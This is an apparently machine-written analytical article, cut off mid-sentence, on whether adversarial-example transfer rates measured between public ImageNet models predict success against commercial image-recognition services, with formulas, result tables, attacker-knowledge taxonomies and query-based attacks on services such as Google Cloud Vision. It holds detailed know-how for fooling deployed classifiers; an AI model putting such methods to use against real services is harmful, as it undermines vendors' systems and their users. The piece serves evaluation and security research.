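# Do transfer attack rates on public ImageNet models predict success against deployed vision services?

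## What the two success rates measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "pug" or "viaduct". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures. An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still recognize what it shows. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described adversarial examples in deep networks. They are a security problem because a picture made to fool one network often fools others, an effect researchers call transfer.

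Commercial image recognition services label pictures that customers send over the internet, but keep the model hidden. An attacker can still download a public model, craft a picture that fools it, and send that picture to the service. Papers usually measure how often such pictures fool a second public model, with both models trained on ImageNet, a research collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Whether this rate predicts the success rate against a deployed service depends partly on what each rate measures.

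### Surrogates, targets and budgets

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker crafts a picture using a model they hold, the *surrogate model*, and sends it unchanged to the *target model*, the one it is meant to fool. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that the attacker has full access to the surrogate's parameters, has no access to the target's, and sends the target no queries while crafting the picture.

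An *untargeted attack* succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer. A *targeted attack* succeeds only if the target gives one particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder. In both cases a *perturbation budget* limits the change, usually through the L-infinity norm, which caps the change to every single pixel value:

$$\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x^{adv}$ is the altered one. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the common budget $\epsilon = 16/255$ lets each value change by at most 16 levels, about 6% of the range.

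The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the surrogate $f$'s output is from the true label $y$. Its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. FGSM takes a single step, moving every value by the full budget in that direction.

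The iterated form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced it as a "straightforward" extension of the fast method. Its best-known version is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step has size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget. I-FGSM is identical except that it starts from the original picture. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

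### The usual zoo experiment

A *model zoo* is a public collection of pretrained models, here mostly trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred attacks using what has become the standard procedure. They used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and crafted most of the adversarial examples on one surrogate, ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps of 1.6/255, just enough to use the full budget, and targeted attacks ran for 300 steps. The targets were other ImageNet models: convolutional networks such as VGG-16 and Inception-v3, vision transformers such as ViT and Swin, and five defended models.

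Some of their success rates, in per cent:

| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | untargeted | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | untargeted | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum) | untargeted | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| DeCoWA (warps the image while crafting) | untargeted | 92.6 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 59.8 | 75.6 |
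| L2T (learns which image transformations to apply) | untargeted | 99.5 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 63.2 | 86.4 |
| OPS (transforms the image and adds random noise while crafting) | untargeted | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| SU (also crafts on random crops) | targeted | 100.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| L2T | targeted | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 |

I-FGSM fools its own surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than the simpler FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the extra steps exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of transfer. Transfer also varies widely between targets. One set of MI-FGSM images fools VGG-16 four times as often as ViT, although both learned the same classes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reported that transfer ranges from "a few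 percent to almost 100%", depending on the source model, target model and dataset. A transfer rate of 90% is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the attack, surrogate, target and budget.

The zoo experiment also gives the attacker an advantage, because the surrogate and the target were both trained on ImageNet. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that nearly all recent methods assume the attacker has the target's training data, or at least a surrogate trained on the same dataset.

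### The two rates and the gap between them

Take $n$ adversarial examples crafted on one surrogate. The *zoo transfer rate* is the share that fool another zoo model $g$:

$$Z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts errors. The *service success rate* is the share of the same images that make a deployed service $s$ err, under a stated scoring rule:

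$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the rule counts } s(x_i^{adv}) \text{ as an error for } y_i\big]$$

The rule has to be explicit because a service uses its own labels and often returns several at once. The rule needs a label mapping, which lists the service's labels that count as correct for each ImageNet class. For a targeted attack, both formulas count images that are given the attacker's chosen label, rather than images that are no longer given their true label.

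The *deployment gap* is the difference, for the same images, attack and budget:

$$D = Z - S$$

If 80% of the images fool the zoo target and 30% fool the service, the gap is 50 percentage points. A negative gap means the service was easier to fool than the zoo target. The gap also depends on which zoo model supplies $Z$. If a service errs on 30% of the MI-FGSM images in the table, the gap is 27.9 points with VGG-16 as the zoo target and −15.5 points with ViT. Because the gap can differ this much for the same service, it should be reported with the name of the zoo target.

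### Images that were already wrong

An image that the target misclassifies before the attack will usually still be misclassified afterward, and counting it as a success inflates the rate. Suppose a target misclassifies 200 of 1,000 clean images, and the attack then causes errors on 300 of the other 800. If the 200 original errors remain, counting them as successes gives a rate of 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. Counting only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack gives 300 out of 800, or 37.5%.

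In general, with a clean error rate $e$ and a true success rate $r$ among images the target had right, the unfiltered rate is

$$e + (1-e)\,r$$

and the inflation is $e(1-r)$. It is largest for weak attacks on inaccurate models and almost disappears when an attack succeeds nearly every time.

This distortion also affects the measured deployment gap. If the attack is equally effective on a service, at 37.5%, but the service misreads only 5% of the clean images, its unfiltered rate is about 40.6%. The zoo model's unfiltered rate is 50%, so the measured gap is more than 9 points even though the true gap is zero.

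Papers differ on whether they exclude images that the target misclassifies before any attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, describes starting from correctly labelled images as an implicit assumption of the field, but not every paper follows it. Li and colleagues use only images that all their targets classify correctly, 5,000 in total, and note that a reasonable success rate often requires this. *Season* (2026) also uses 5,000 images, but selects those that the *surrogate* classifies correctly, so its count still includes the targets' own errors. The success-rate formula in Wang and colleagues does not exclude misclassified images.

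Their results seem to show this problem on one defended target, an adversarially trained model, which learned from adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. The success rates of the gradient-based attacks range from 15.7% to 88.3% on Swin, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on the adversarially trained model. Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the most likely explanation for why no attack scores below 39.7% is that the model misclassified many of these images before any attack. Without accounting for those errors, I-FGSM would seem to work better on the defended model (39.7%) than on undefended VGG-16 (36.5%).

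For a deployment gap, the clean filter has to keep only the images that both the zoo target and the service classify correctly before the attack, and $Z$ and $S$ must both use that set. These images are probably easier than a service's ordinary traffic, so the filtered rates may understate how often an attack would succeed on harder images.

### Two senses of "predict"

A zoo rate could predict an attack's *level* of success on a service, so that an attack with an 80% success rate in the zoo would have a rate near 80% on the service, or another rate that a known rule gives. Or it could predict only the *ranking* of attacks, so that the attack that does best in the zoo also does best on the service, whatever its success rate there.

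Success rates on a public ImageNet model can predict how attacks rank against a deployed service without predicting their success rates there, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three attacks reach 90%, 60% and 30% on a public model, and 45%, 30% and 15% on a service. The order stays the same, but every rate halves. If the attacks instead reach 62%, 60% and 58% on the public model, and 58%, 60% and 62% on the service, no rate changes by more than 4 points, but the order reverses.

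The ranking is enough for choosing which attacks to include in a test with a limited number of queries, but judging how exposed a service is requires the level. In most papers that propose a new attack, the claim is about ranking, because the argument is that the new method beats the old ones.

Attack rankings may not carry over to deployed services either, since they change even among the public models. DeCoWA beats L2T on VGG-16, by 98.7% to 95.1%, but loses to it on Swin, by 75.6% to 86.4%. OPS has the highest untargeted success rate on every unseen model in the table, but its targeted success rate on VGG-16 is only 19.7%, compared with 80.5% for L2T. Wang and colleagues also found that several later gradient-based attacks fail to beat an older one, VMI-FGSM, when all of them run under the same settings. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested four deployed services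 and found that some laboratory rules about what transfers best held there, while others failed.

### How the belief in transfer to services arose

Confidence that transfer attacks work on commercial systems goes back to three papers from 2016. They report high success rates, but the meaning of those rates depends on whose data the attacked model was trained on.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on a model hosted by MetaMind, a company that let customers train classifiers online. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and MetaMind's system trained a classifier on them with 94.97% accuracy, without disclosing its design. The researchers trained their own surrogate rather than taking one from a public model zoo. They used the MetaMind model to label 150 other MNIST digits and trained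 a network on the results. They then repeatedly generated new images in the directions where their network's output changed fastest, labeled these with the MetaMind model, and retrained the network. FGSM images crafted on this surrogate fooled the MetaMind model 84.24% of the time. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) did the same with Amazon's and Google's machine-learning platforms in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. With 800 queries to each, they reached success rates of 96.19% on Amazon and 88.94% on Google. Here too, the researchers had uploaded the MNIST training set themselves. They later learned from Amazon's documentation that its platform fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear model. Their best surrogate at 800 queries was also a logistic regression.

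Images the models already misclassified before the attack matter little in these results. The Amazon model had a clean accuracy of 92.17%, so at most 783 of its errors on the 10,000 test digits predate the attack, and excluding those images leaves a success rate of about 95.9%. The same correction lowers Google's rate to about 88.0%. The perturbation budget matters more, because all three figures come from $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times the 16/255 used in today's model-zoo experiments. The test images were also small grey digits instead of photographs.

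These experiments showed that hiding a model's design offers little protection when an attacker can query it, but they did not test a ready-made vision service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes Google's Prediction API, which Papernot and colleagues attacked, from its Cloud Vision API. The Prediction API trains on the customer's own data, while the Cloud Vision API works "out-of-the-box" after training on large amounts of Google's data. A high success rate against the Prediction API is therefore weak evidence that an attack would succeed against Cloud Vision.

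The third paper, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), addresses the question much more directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, its training data or its full set of labels. They did not upload any training data or use queries to build a surrogate. They chose 100 ImageNet photographs that five public models all classified correctly, and checked by eye that Clarifai also labelled them correctly. They then made 100 untargeted and 100 targeted adversarial versions using VGG-16 alone, and the same numbers using an ensemble, a group of four models that the attacker tries to fool together. They submitted all 400 to Clarifai.

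Liu and colleagues report only that "most" of the untargeted images transferred, so nobody can compute a deployment gap from them. Among the targeted images, Clarifai returned labels irrelevant to the true content for 57% of those generated with VGG-16 and 76% of those generated with the ensemble. It returned a label close to the one the attacker chose for 2% and 18%, respectively.

The last two figures can be roughly compared with success on a public model, because the same images were also tested on ResNet-152, which was not used to craft them. The ensemble images produced the chosen label in 38% of cases on ResNet-152 and 18% on Clarifai, a gap of 20 points. With 100 images, the sampling error on that gap is around 12 points either way. Using the same scoring rule for both would probably widen the gap, because ResNet-152 had to return the exact class, while a nearby label judged by eye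 was enough on Clarifai. For the VGG-16 images, both rates were 2%, so the gap was zero only because the attack rarely worked on either target.

The perturbation was also large by current standards. The ensemble's targeted images differ from the originals by about 31 levels per pixel value (root mean square), whereas a budget of 16/255 would allow at most 16. The Clarifai result is therefore evidence that images crafted on ImageNet models can mislead a service with unknown training data, but it comes from one service, 100 photographs and large perturbations.

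## Stating what the attacker knows about the service

Researchers call the attacks on Clarifai and on Amazon's platform *black-box* attacks, meaning that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. But Papernot and colleagues had supplied the training data for the model on Amazon's platform, while Liu and colleagues knew nothing about Clarifai's training data. A success rate against a service is hard to interpret without a fuller statement of what the attacker knew.

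### Four questions about the attacker

Suya and colleagues sorted their 164 attacks by four questions:

- Query access: can the attacker send images to the model and see its answers before submitting the final image?
- Feedback: does the model return only a label, confidence scores for the $k$ most likely labels (*top-k*), or scores for every label?
- Data quality: how far do the attacker's images and labels overlap with the kind the model learned from (not at all, partly or completely)?
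- Data quantity: does the attacker have enough images to train a decent model?

An attacker gets feedback only by sending queries, so the first two questions give four columns: no queries, and queries with each of the three kinds of feedback. The two data questions give six rows, which makes 24 cells.

An attacker who downloads a pretrained model needs no images for training. Suya and colleagues count the quantity of data as insufficient in that case, and judge its quality by what the downloaded model learned from. This puts the usual zoo experiment in the cell for no queries, complete overlap and insufficient data, which they describe as the most explored setting in the literature. Someone attacking a commercial service is usually in a different position:

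| | Zoo experiment | Typical commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Queries before the final image | none | possible, but limited by price or rate |
| Feedback | none | scores for a few top labels |
| Overlap with the training data | complete | none, or partial if the vendor used public datasets |
| Attacker's own data | none needed | plentiful, but only loosely similar |

Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of the 24 cells. The empty cells include the eight where the attacker has plenty of data with partial or no overlap. Five of the six top-k cells are empty, even though Google and Clarifai both return scores for only some of their labels. The attacker in the right-hand column, with top-k feedback and plenty of loosely similar data, therefore falls in an empty cell.

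Some of these cells may be empty because the problem is hard. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a random search that normally uses every score, to use only the top score. It beat the one earlier top-k attack but usually did worse than an attack that saw only labels, despite having more information. Scores clearly can help, since they report 20% success for the best label-only attack after 10,000 queries and nearly 100% for attacks that see every score. How much a top-k attacker could achieve is still unknown.

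The same survey shows how unequal knowledge can distort a comparison. ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogates, needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the Square Attack, which used none. When Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates, its average fell to 117 queries. This version first submitted images crafted on the surrogates and searched only where those images failed.

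### Architecture, training method and defences

The four questions leave out the model's design. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the attacker's knowledge as a list:

$$\kappa = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, \mathbf{w})$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the input features (for images, the pixels), $f$ the learning algorithm, including the type of model, and $\mathbf{w}$ the learned parameters. A hat marks anything the attacker must replace with a substitute. An experiment that transfers attacks between public ImageNet models with different architectures is $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, \hat f, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$, because the surrogate and target share their training data. Against most services, the attacker must also replace the training data, so $\mathcal{D}$ becomes $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$.

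Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, sort the attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, its data, its training and its defences. None of the 83 papers they gathered gave the attacker any information about defences. Most of the transfer attacks they examined closely trained surrogates with the target's own procedure, usually without listing this as an assumption. An experiment on a model zoo can therefore give the attacker the target's training method as well as its data.

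### Four meanings of "disclosed"

Calling a service "disclosed" may mean that the attacker knows the vendor, that the vendor has published the design or data, that a paper names the service, or that the vendor has heard about the attack. Each of these should affect the success rate differently.

Knowing the vendor cannot change the result for an image the attacker has already crafted, since the service will return the same answer either way. It can help before that, because the attacker can read the documentation, learn what labels the service uses and open an account to send queries. Papernot and colleagues, for instance, could have learned from Amazon's documentation which type of surrogate to train. Knowing the vendor should therefore raise the rate or leave it unchanged. There seems to be no controlled test of how much it raises the rate.

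A published architecture or training set should raise the transfer rate more directly, because the attacker can choose a surrogate closer to the target. Demontis and colleagues show that transfer improves when the surrogate's gradients point in similar directions to the target's, so that a change to the image that harms one model also harms the other.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues ran the most systematic test of known and unknown components in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023). They had tried to test commercial services but did not know what data to train a surrogate on, so they built a laboratory version of the problem. They trained 72 models, one for each combination of three two-class tasks (such as cats against dogs), two search engines as image sources, four levels of class balance and three architectures. They then attacked each model with every surrogate trained for the same task. *Deepfake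 detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies a reduced version of the scheme to detectors of faked media.

Alecci and colleagues found that attacks worked much better when surrogate and target shared an architecture, and describe attacks across architectures as almost unsuccessful. Class balance in the target's training data also mattered. Images from a rare class were easy to disguise as the common class, but the reverse was very hard. Differences in data source also had some effect. The tasks were small, and Alecci and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to models with many classes.

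The zoo results of Wang and colleagues suggest that how much an attacker loses by not knowing the architecture depends heavily on the attack. I-FGSM loses most of its success when transferred from ResNet-50, the surrogate, to VGG-16, while OPS loses almost none. Keeping an architecture secret may therefore protect a service against older attacks but do little against the best current ones, at least when the surrogate and the service share training data.

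Other comparisons also point both ways:

- *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that adding VGG-11 to a group of surrogates raised targeted success on the related VGG-16 from 54% to 85%. Part of that gain may come simply from having one more surrogate.
- Suciu, Marginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found that hiding the architecture added no significant protection. They were studying poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training data, so the result may not carry over to altered test images.
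- *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an attacker who knows everything except the learned parameters. The experiment used 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 MNIST digits and 100 target networks with the same design and training set. For most digits, the expected transfer rate was low or negligible.

All of these are laboratory results. No one seems to have run a controlled test on a service that compares surrogates chosen with and without the vendor's information, using the same images and budget. The nearest practical case is what Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call gray-box access in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*. In this case, the attacker and the service share a component such as a public *backbone*, a pretrained network on which the vendor builds its own model. A vendor that names its backbone discloses part of its architecture and perhaps some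 of its training data, even if its own photographs stay private.

Naming the service in a paper lets other researchers check the result. *Fawkes* (Shan et al., 2020) introduced a tool that alters people's photographs so that face recognition systems learn the wrong features, and reported 100% protection against Microsoft's Azure Face service. A year later, *LowKey* (Cherepanova et al., 2021), which introduced a rival tool, reported that Azure still recognized 74.2% of the test images of people whose photographs Fawkes had altered. Readers can see this conflict only because both papers named the service. The set-ups differed, so the conflict does not show whether the service had changed or the first test had been easier.

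Telling the vendor about an attack should lower its success rate at the next test, if the vendor acts. Security researchers usually follow *responsible disclosure*, which *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes as notifying the affected parties first and publishing after a reasonable time. *Whisper Leak* (2025) presents an attack that exploits information leaking from language-model services. Its team began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while other providers had declined and several had not replied. The team collected all its results before the fixes. Although this attack did not target image classifiers, the mixed response shows that notifying a vendor is weak evidence that the service has changed.

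The evidence that vendors respond to attacks is weaker for vision services. *Enabling Trust in Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports a test of 400 photographs of assault rifles, altered with four standard attacks crafted on two ResNets. Only about 3.5% to 10% got past an image-analysis service. Either the service could detect published attacks, or the attacks transferred poorly. Some altered images caused an error message while random noise did not, which fits the first explanation but does not prove it. A vendor can also learn of an attack without a private warning. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021. When an attack works less often after publication, as with an older adversarial image that failed against Google Cloud Vision by 2019, the vendor may have responded to the attack or simply updated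 its model.

### What a few queries add

A small number of queries can change the result more than any of these forms of disclosure. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, used 20 public ImageNet models as surrogates and let the target's answers decide how much weight each one received. For a set of weights $w_1,\dots,w_{20}$ that add up to 1, they craft the image

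$$x^{*}(\mathbf{w}) = \arg\min_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\,\ell_i(x)$$

within the perturbation budget. The loss $\ell_i$ is low when surrogate $i$ gives the kind of answer the attacker wants. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with equal weights, craft an image and submit it.
2. If it fails, pick one surrogate and craft two new images, one with that surrogate's weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower.
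3. Submit these images, stopping at the first success. If both fail, keep the weights that brought the target closer to the wanted answer and move to another surrogate.

The attack needs few queries because the attacker searches over only 20 numbers instead of the many thousands of pixel values in an image. Cai and colleagues tested it on 100 images that Google Cloud Vision classified correctly, allowing changes of up to 12/255. They changed the top label for 91% of the images, with an average of 2.9 queries.

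The Google result measures more than transfer, because the attack used the service's responses to choose later images. Let $S(q)$ be the share of images for which at least one of the first $q$ submissions succeeds. A transfer attack gives $S(1)$, while the Google result is $S(q)$ for some larger $q$. $S(q)$ can be much higher than $S(1)$ even when the average number of queries is small. In targeted attacks on the public model VGG-19, success rose from 54% on the first query to 96% within 50, with an average of about three queries.

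Cai and colleagues' main results for Google do not include $S(1)$, and the average of 2.9 queries barely narrows it down. Suppose their usual limit of 50 queries applied. The nine failures alone would then bring the average over all 100 images to 4.5, so the 2.9 must cover only the 91 successes. Those successes took about 264 queries in total, which is possible whether none of them came on the first query or 87 did. The transfer rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 87%.

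Subtracting the 91% from a rate on public models also doesn't give a reliable deployment gap. With equal weights, the same method reached over 94% on public models at the first query in untargeted attacks, a difference of about 3 points. But those images had a budget of 16/255 and one attempt, while the Google images had a smaller budget and several attempts. The smaller budget makes the service look harder to fool and the extra attempts make it look easier, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

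Extra attempts help even when the attacker learns only whether the last image worked. In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, an attacker repeatedly refined each image on ten surrogate models and resubmitted it until the target gave the chosen label. Allowing up to 1,000 queries instead of one raised success from 47% to 82% on VGG-16 and from 12% to 26% on Inception-v3.

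Without surrogates, an attacker usually needs many more queries. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) searched directly over changes to the image and succeeded on 70% of 50 images after 5,000 calls to Google Cloud Vision. They had the harder goal of removing all three of the original top labels, so the contrast with 2.9 queries exaggerates the value of surrogates. *DP-TRAE* (2025) combines surrogates with direct search and reports 92% success on 50 images against Baidu's image recognition service. Many of those attacks succeeded before the queries ran out, but the success rate again reflects both transfer and search.

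### A worked specification

Imagine a service that labels customers' holiday photographs and returns up to five labels with scores. The vendor says that it built the model on a public ResNet-50, but keeps its training photographs private. A tester could specify two attackers:

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and budget | untargeted, 16/255 | untargeted, 16/255 |
| Submissions per image | 1 | up to 20 |
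| Feedback used | none | five labels with scores |
| Service's training data | unknown, treated as no overlap | unknown, treated as no overlap |
| Attacker's own training images | none; uses public models | none; uses public models |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 backbone known | ResNet-50 backbone known |
| Final parameters, preprocessing and defences | unknown | unknown |
| Vendor | named in the test report; not told before the test | named in the test report; not told before the test |

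The tester should also record the test date and when the vendor is told, so that a later tester knows which results came before any response from the vendor.

Suppose the tester uses 400 photographs that both the service and a zoo target label correctly. The first adversarial image for each photograph fools the zoo target 80% of the time. Attacker A fools the service on 120 photographs, or 30%, so the deployment gap is 50 percentage points. Attacker B fools it on 260, or 65%, but subtracting this from 80% would compare one attempt on the zoo target with up to 20 on the service. To measure a gap for attacker B, the tester has to run the same search against the zoo target, with up to 20 submissions per photograph and only the top five scores.

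## Choosing surrogates when the training data is unknown

Most testers who cannot see a service's training data will download a public ImageNet model as their surrogate, but the literature offers little guidance on how well this works when the target was trained on different data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed the experiments behind 18 attack techniques. The surrogate and target had overlapping labels in every case and overlapping training data in all but two.

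### Why shared training data helps an attacker

A classifier learns whatever features separate the classes in its training pictures, so two networks trained on the same pictures and labels tend to learn similar features even if their designs differ. A change that disturbs one of these features is likely to disturb both networks. Jalwana and colleagues state a version of this as a lemma, but support it with an informal argument, not a proof. They add that a typical input has about 150,000 pixel values, far too many for any dataset to determine what natural photographs look like. Networks trained on different samples therefore learn different internal representations.

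The list of classes also matters because an untargeted attack usually pushes a picture across whichever class boundary is easiest to cross. ImageNet has more than 110 dog breeds, so the easiest way to make an ImageNet model misclassify a pug may be to make it look like another breed. A second ImageNet model has nearly the same boundary, so the attack transfers. A service that labels every breed "dog" has no boundary there, so the attack may not change its answer.

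Transfer rates measured between models in a public zoo reflect both advantages. An attacker targeting a deployed service may lack one or both, and researchers have run several experiments to measure how much this lowers the success rate.

### Surrogates trained on scraped photographs

Jalwana and colleagues collected about 2 million pictures for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from sources such as Flickr and Google. In their main experiments, they used only a small part of this collection to train surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes (the results tables list 24 instead of 25), such as tanks, police vans and koalas, with about 1,000 pictures per class. Ten of the 25 labels do not exist in ImageNet.

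They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a perturbation meant to fool a group of surrogates on any picture. The targets were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet. The score is the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. This is lower than the success rate on pictures the target had classified correctly. For example, if a model with 80% accuracy loses 56 points, the attack has made 70% of its correct answers wrong.

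For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates that shared the targets' ImageNet data and all 1,000 classes:

| Surrogates | Scraped data, 14 classes | Scraped data, 24 classes | ImageNet data, 1,000 classes | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 | 3.91 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 | 10.37 |
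| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 | 13.82 |

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge of the target inflates transfer rates. The direction is consistent across the three groups, but the differences of 4 to 14 points cannot be attributed to shared data alone, because the ImageNet surrogates also had about 40 times as many classes and were trained on more than a million images instead of roughly 24,000. The number of classes matters in the first row, where going from 14 to 24 classes adds 13.6 points without any ImageNet data, but in the third row the same step lowers the score by 2.9 points.

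Adding surrogates also seems to help more when they share training data with the target. Adding ResNet-34 to the first group raised the drop by 14.1 points with ImageNet surrogates, but by only 4.2 points with the 24-class surrogates. If this holds more widely, zoo experiments overstate how much an attacker gains against a service by adding surrogates.

The same paper includes a reversed test, which is closer to what most testers do. The surrogates were public ImageNet models, and the targets were trained on the scraped pictures. Against 24-class targets, the three groups caused drops of 27.31, 59.25 and 58.34 points. Compared with the shared-data results, the first group loses 30 points, up from 4 in the unreversed test, while the other two lose 8 and 14. Jalwana and colleagues argue that transfer improves as the surrogate's and target's class counts get closer. But the first group caused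 a much larger drop against 14-class targets (43.87 points) than against 24-class ones, which is the opposite of that pattern. All of these attacks were trained and tested on just six classes, so much of the variation may be noise.

### Separating the pictures from the classes

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, came closer to isolating the effect of the pictures. They built two datasets from ImageNet, A and B, each with 15 broad classes. Each broad class combines up to five ImageNet classes. Ten of them appear in both datasets but contain different pictures. "Bird", for example, covers jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B.

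The target was a DenseNet-121 trained on B, and the surrogates were ResNet-50 models with three different training sets. The researchers ran two targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, using only pictures that both models classified correctly. One was a targeted form of MI-FGSM, which works on the surrogate's final class scores. The other, a feature attack, also changes how five of the surrogate's intermediate layers represent the picture. Each cell gives the percentage of pictures that received any wrong label, then the percentage that received the chosen one:

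| Surrogate's training data | Targeted MI-FGSM | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| B: same pictures, same 15 classes | 33.5 / 21.4 | 81.8 / 78.5 |
| A: no shared pictures, 10 shared classes | 37.8 / 11.7 | 77.0 / 63.1 |
| All of ImageNet: includes B's pictures, 1,000 classes | 16.4 / 3.3 | 48.8 / 36.3 |

Without shared training pictures, the feature attack loses about 5 points of error and 15 points of targeted success. With the roles of A and B swapped, it loses 6.5 and 21.6 points. Training on different pictures therefore hurts attackers mostly when they want a particular wrong answer.

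The MI-FGSM images caused slightly more errors without shared pictures than with them. This may be because the test pictures came from the surrogate's dataset. The target correctly classified 95.5% of B's test pictures in the shared classes, but only 87.9% of A's. Even the A pictures it got right were probably closer to its class boundaries, which makes the effect of losing shared data look smaller than it is. The same bias can affect tests of a service, whose training pictures may look quite different from the tester's.

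The last row is the most relevant to someone who attacks a service with a public ImageNet model. This surrogate was trained on all of the target's pictures, yet it did much worse than the surrogate trained on none of them. In this experiment, the mismatch between the surrogate's 1,000 narrow classes and the target's 15 broad ones hurt transfer far more than a lack of shared pictures did. Leaving the final class scores out of the feature attack raised its results from 48.8% to 59.2% and from 36.3% to 45.5%, which suggests that relying on the surrogate's narrow class boundaries made the attack transfer less well.

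Attacks also transfer less well from a surrogate with too few classes. Against a DenseNet-121 trained on all of ImageNet, the feature attack produced error rates of 59.3% from the 15-class surrogate trained on A, 81.1% from a 20-class surrogate and 90.9% from a surrogate with all 1,000 classes.

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied class overlap and image overlap separately while keeping the size of the training set constant. The surrogate and target each learned half of a dataset's classes, such as 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs. The researchers changed how many classes the two models shared, and what percentage of the images in those shared classes both had seen, from 0% to 100%. They trained new models for every combination and averaged five runs. They measured success by how much accuracy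 the target lost on the shared classes.

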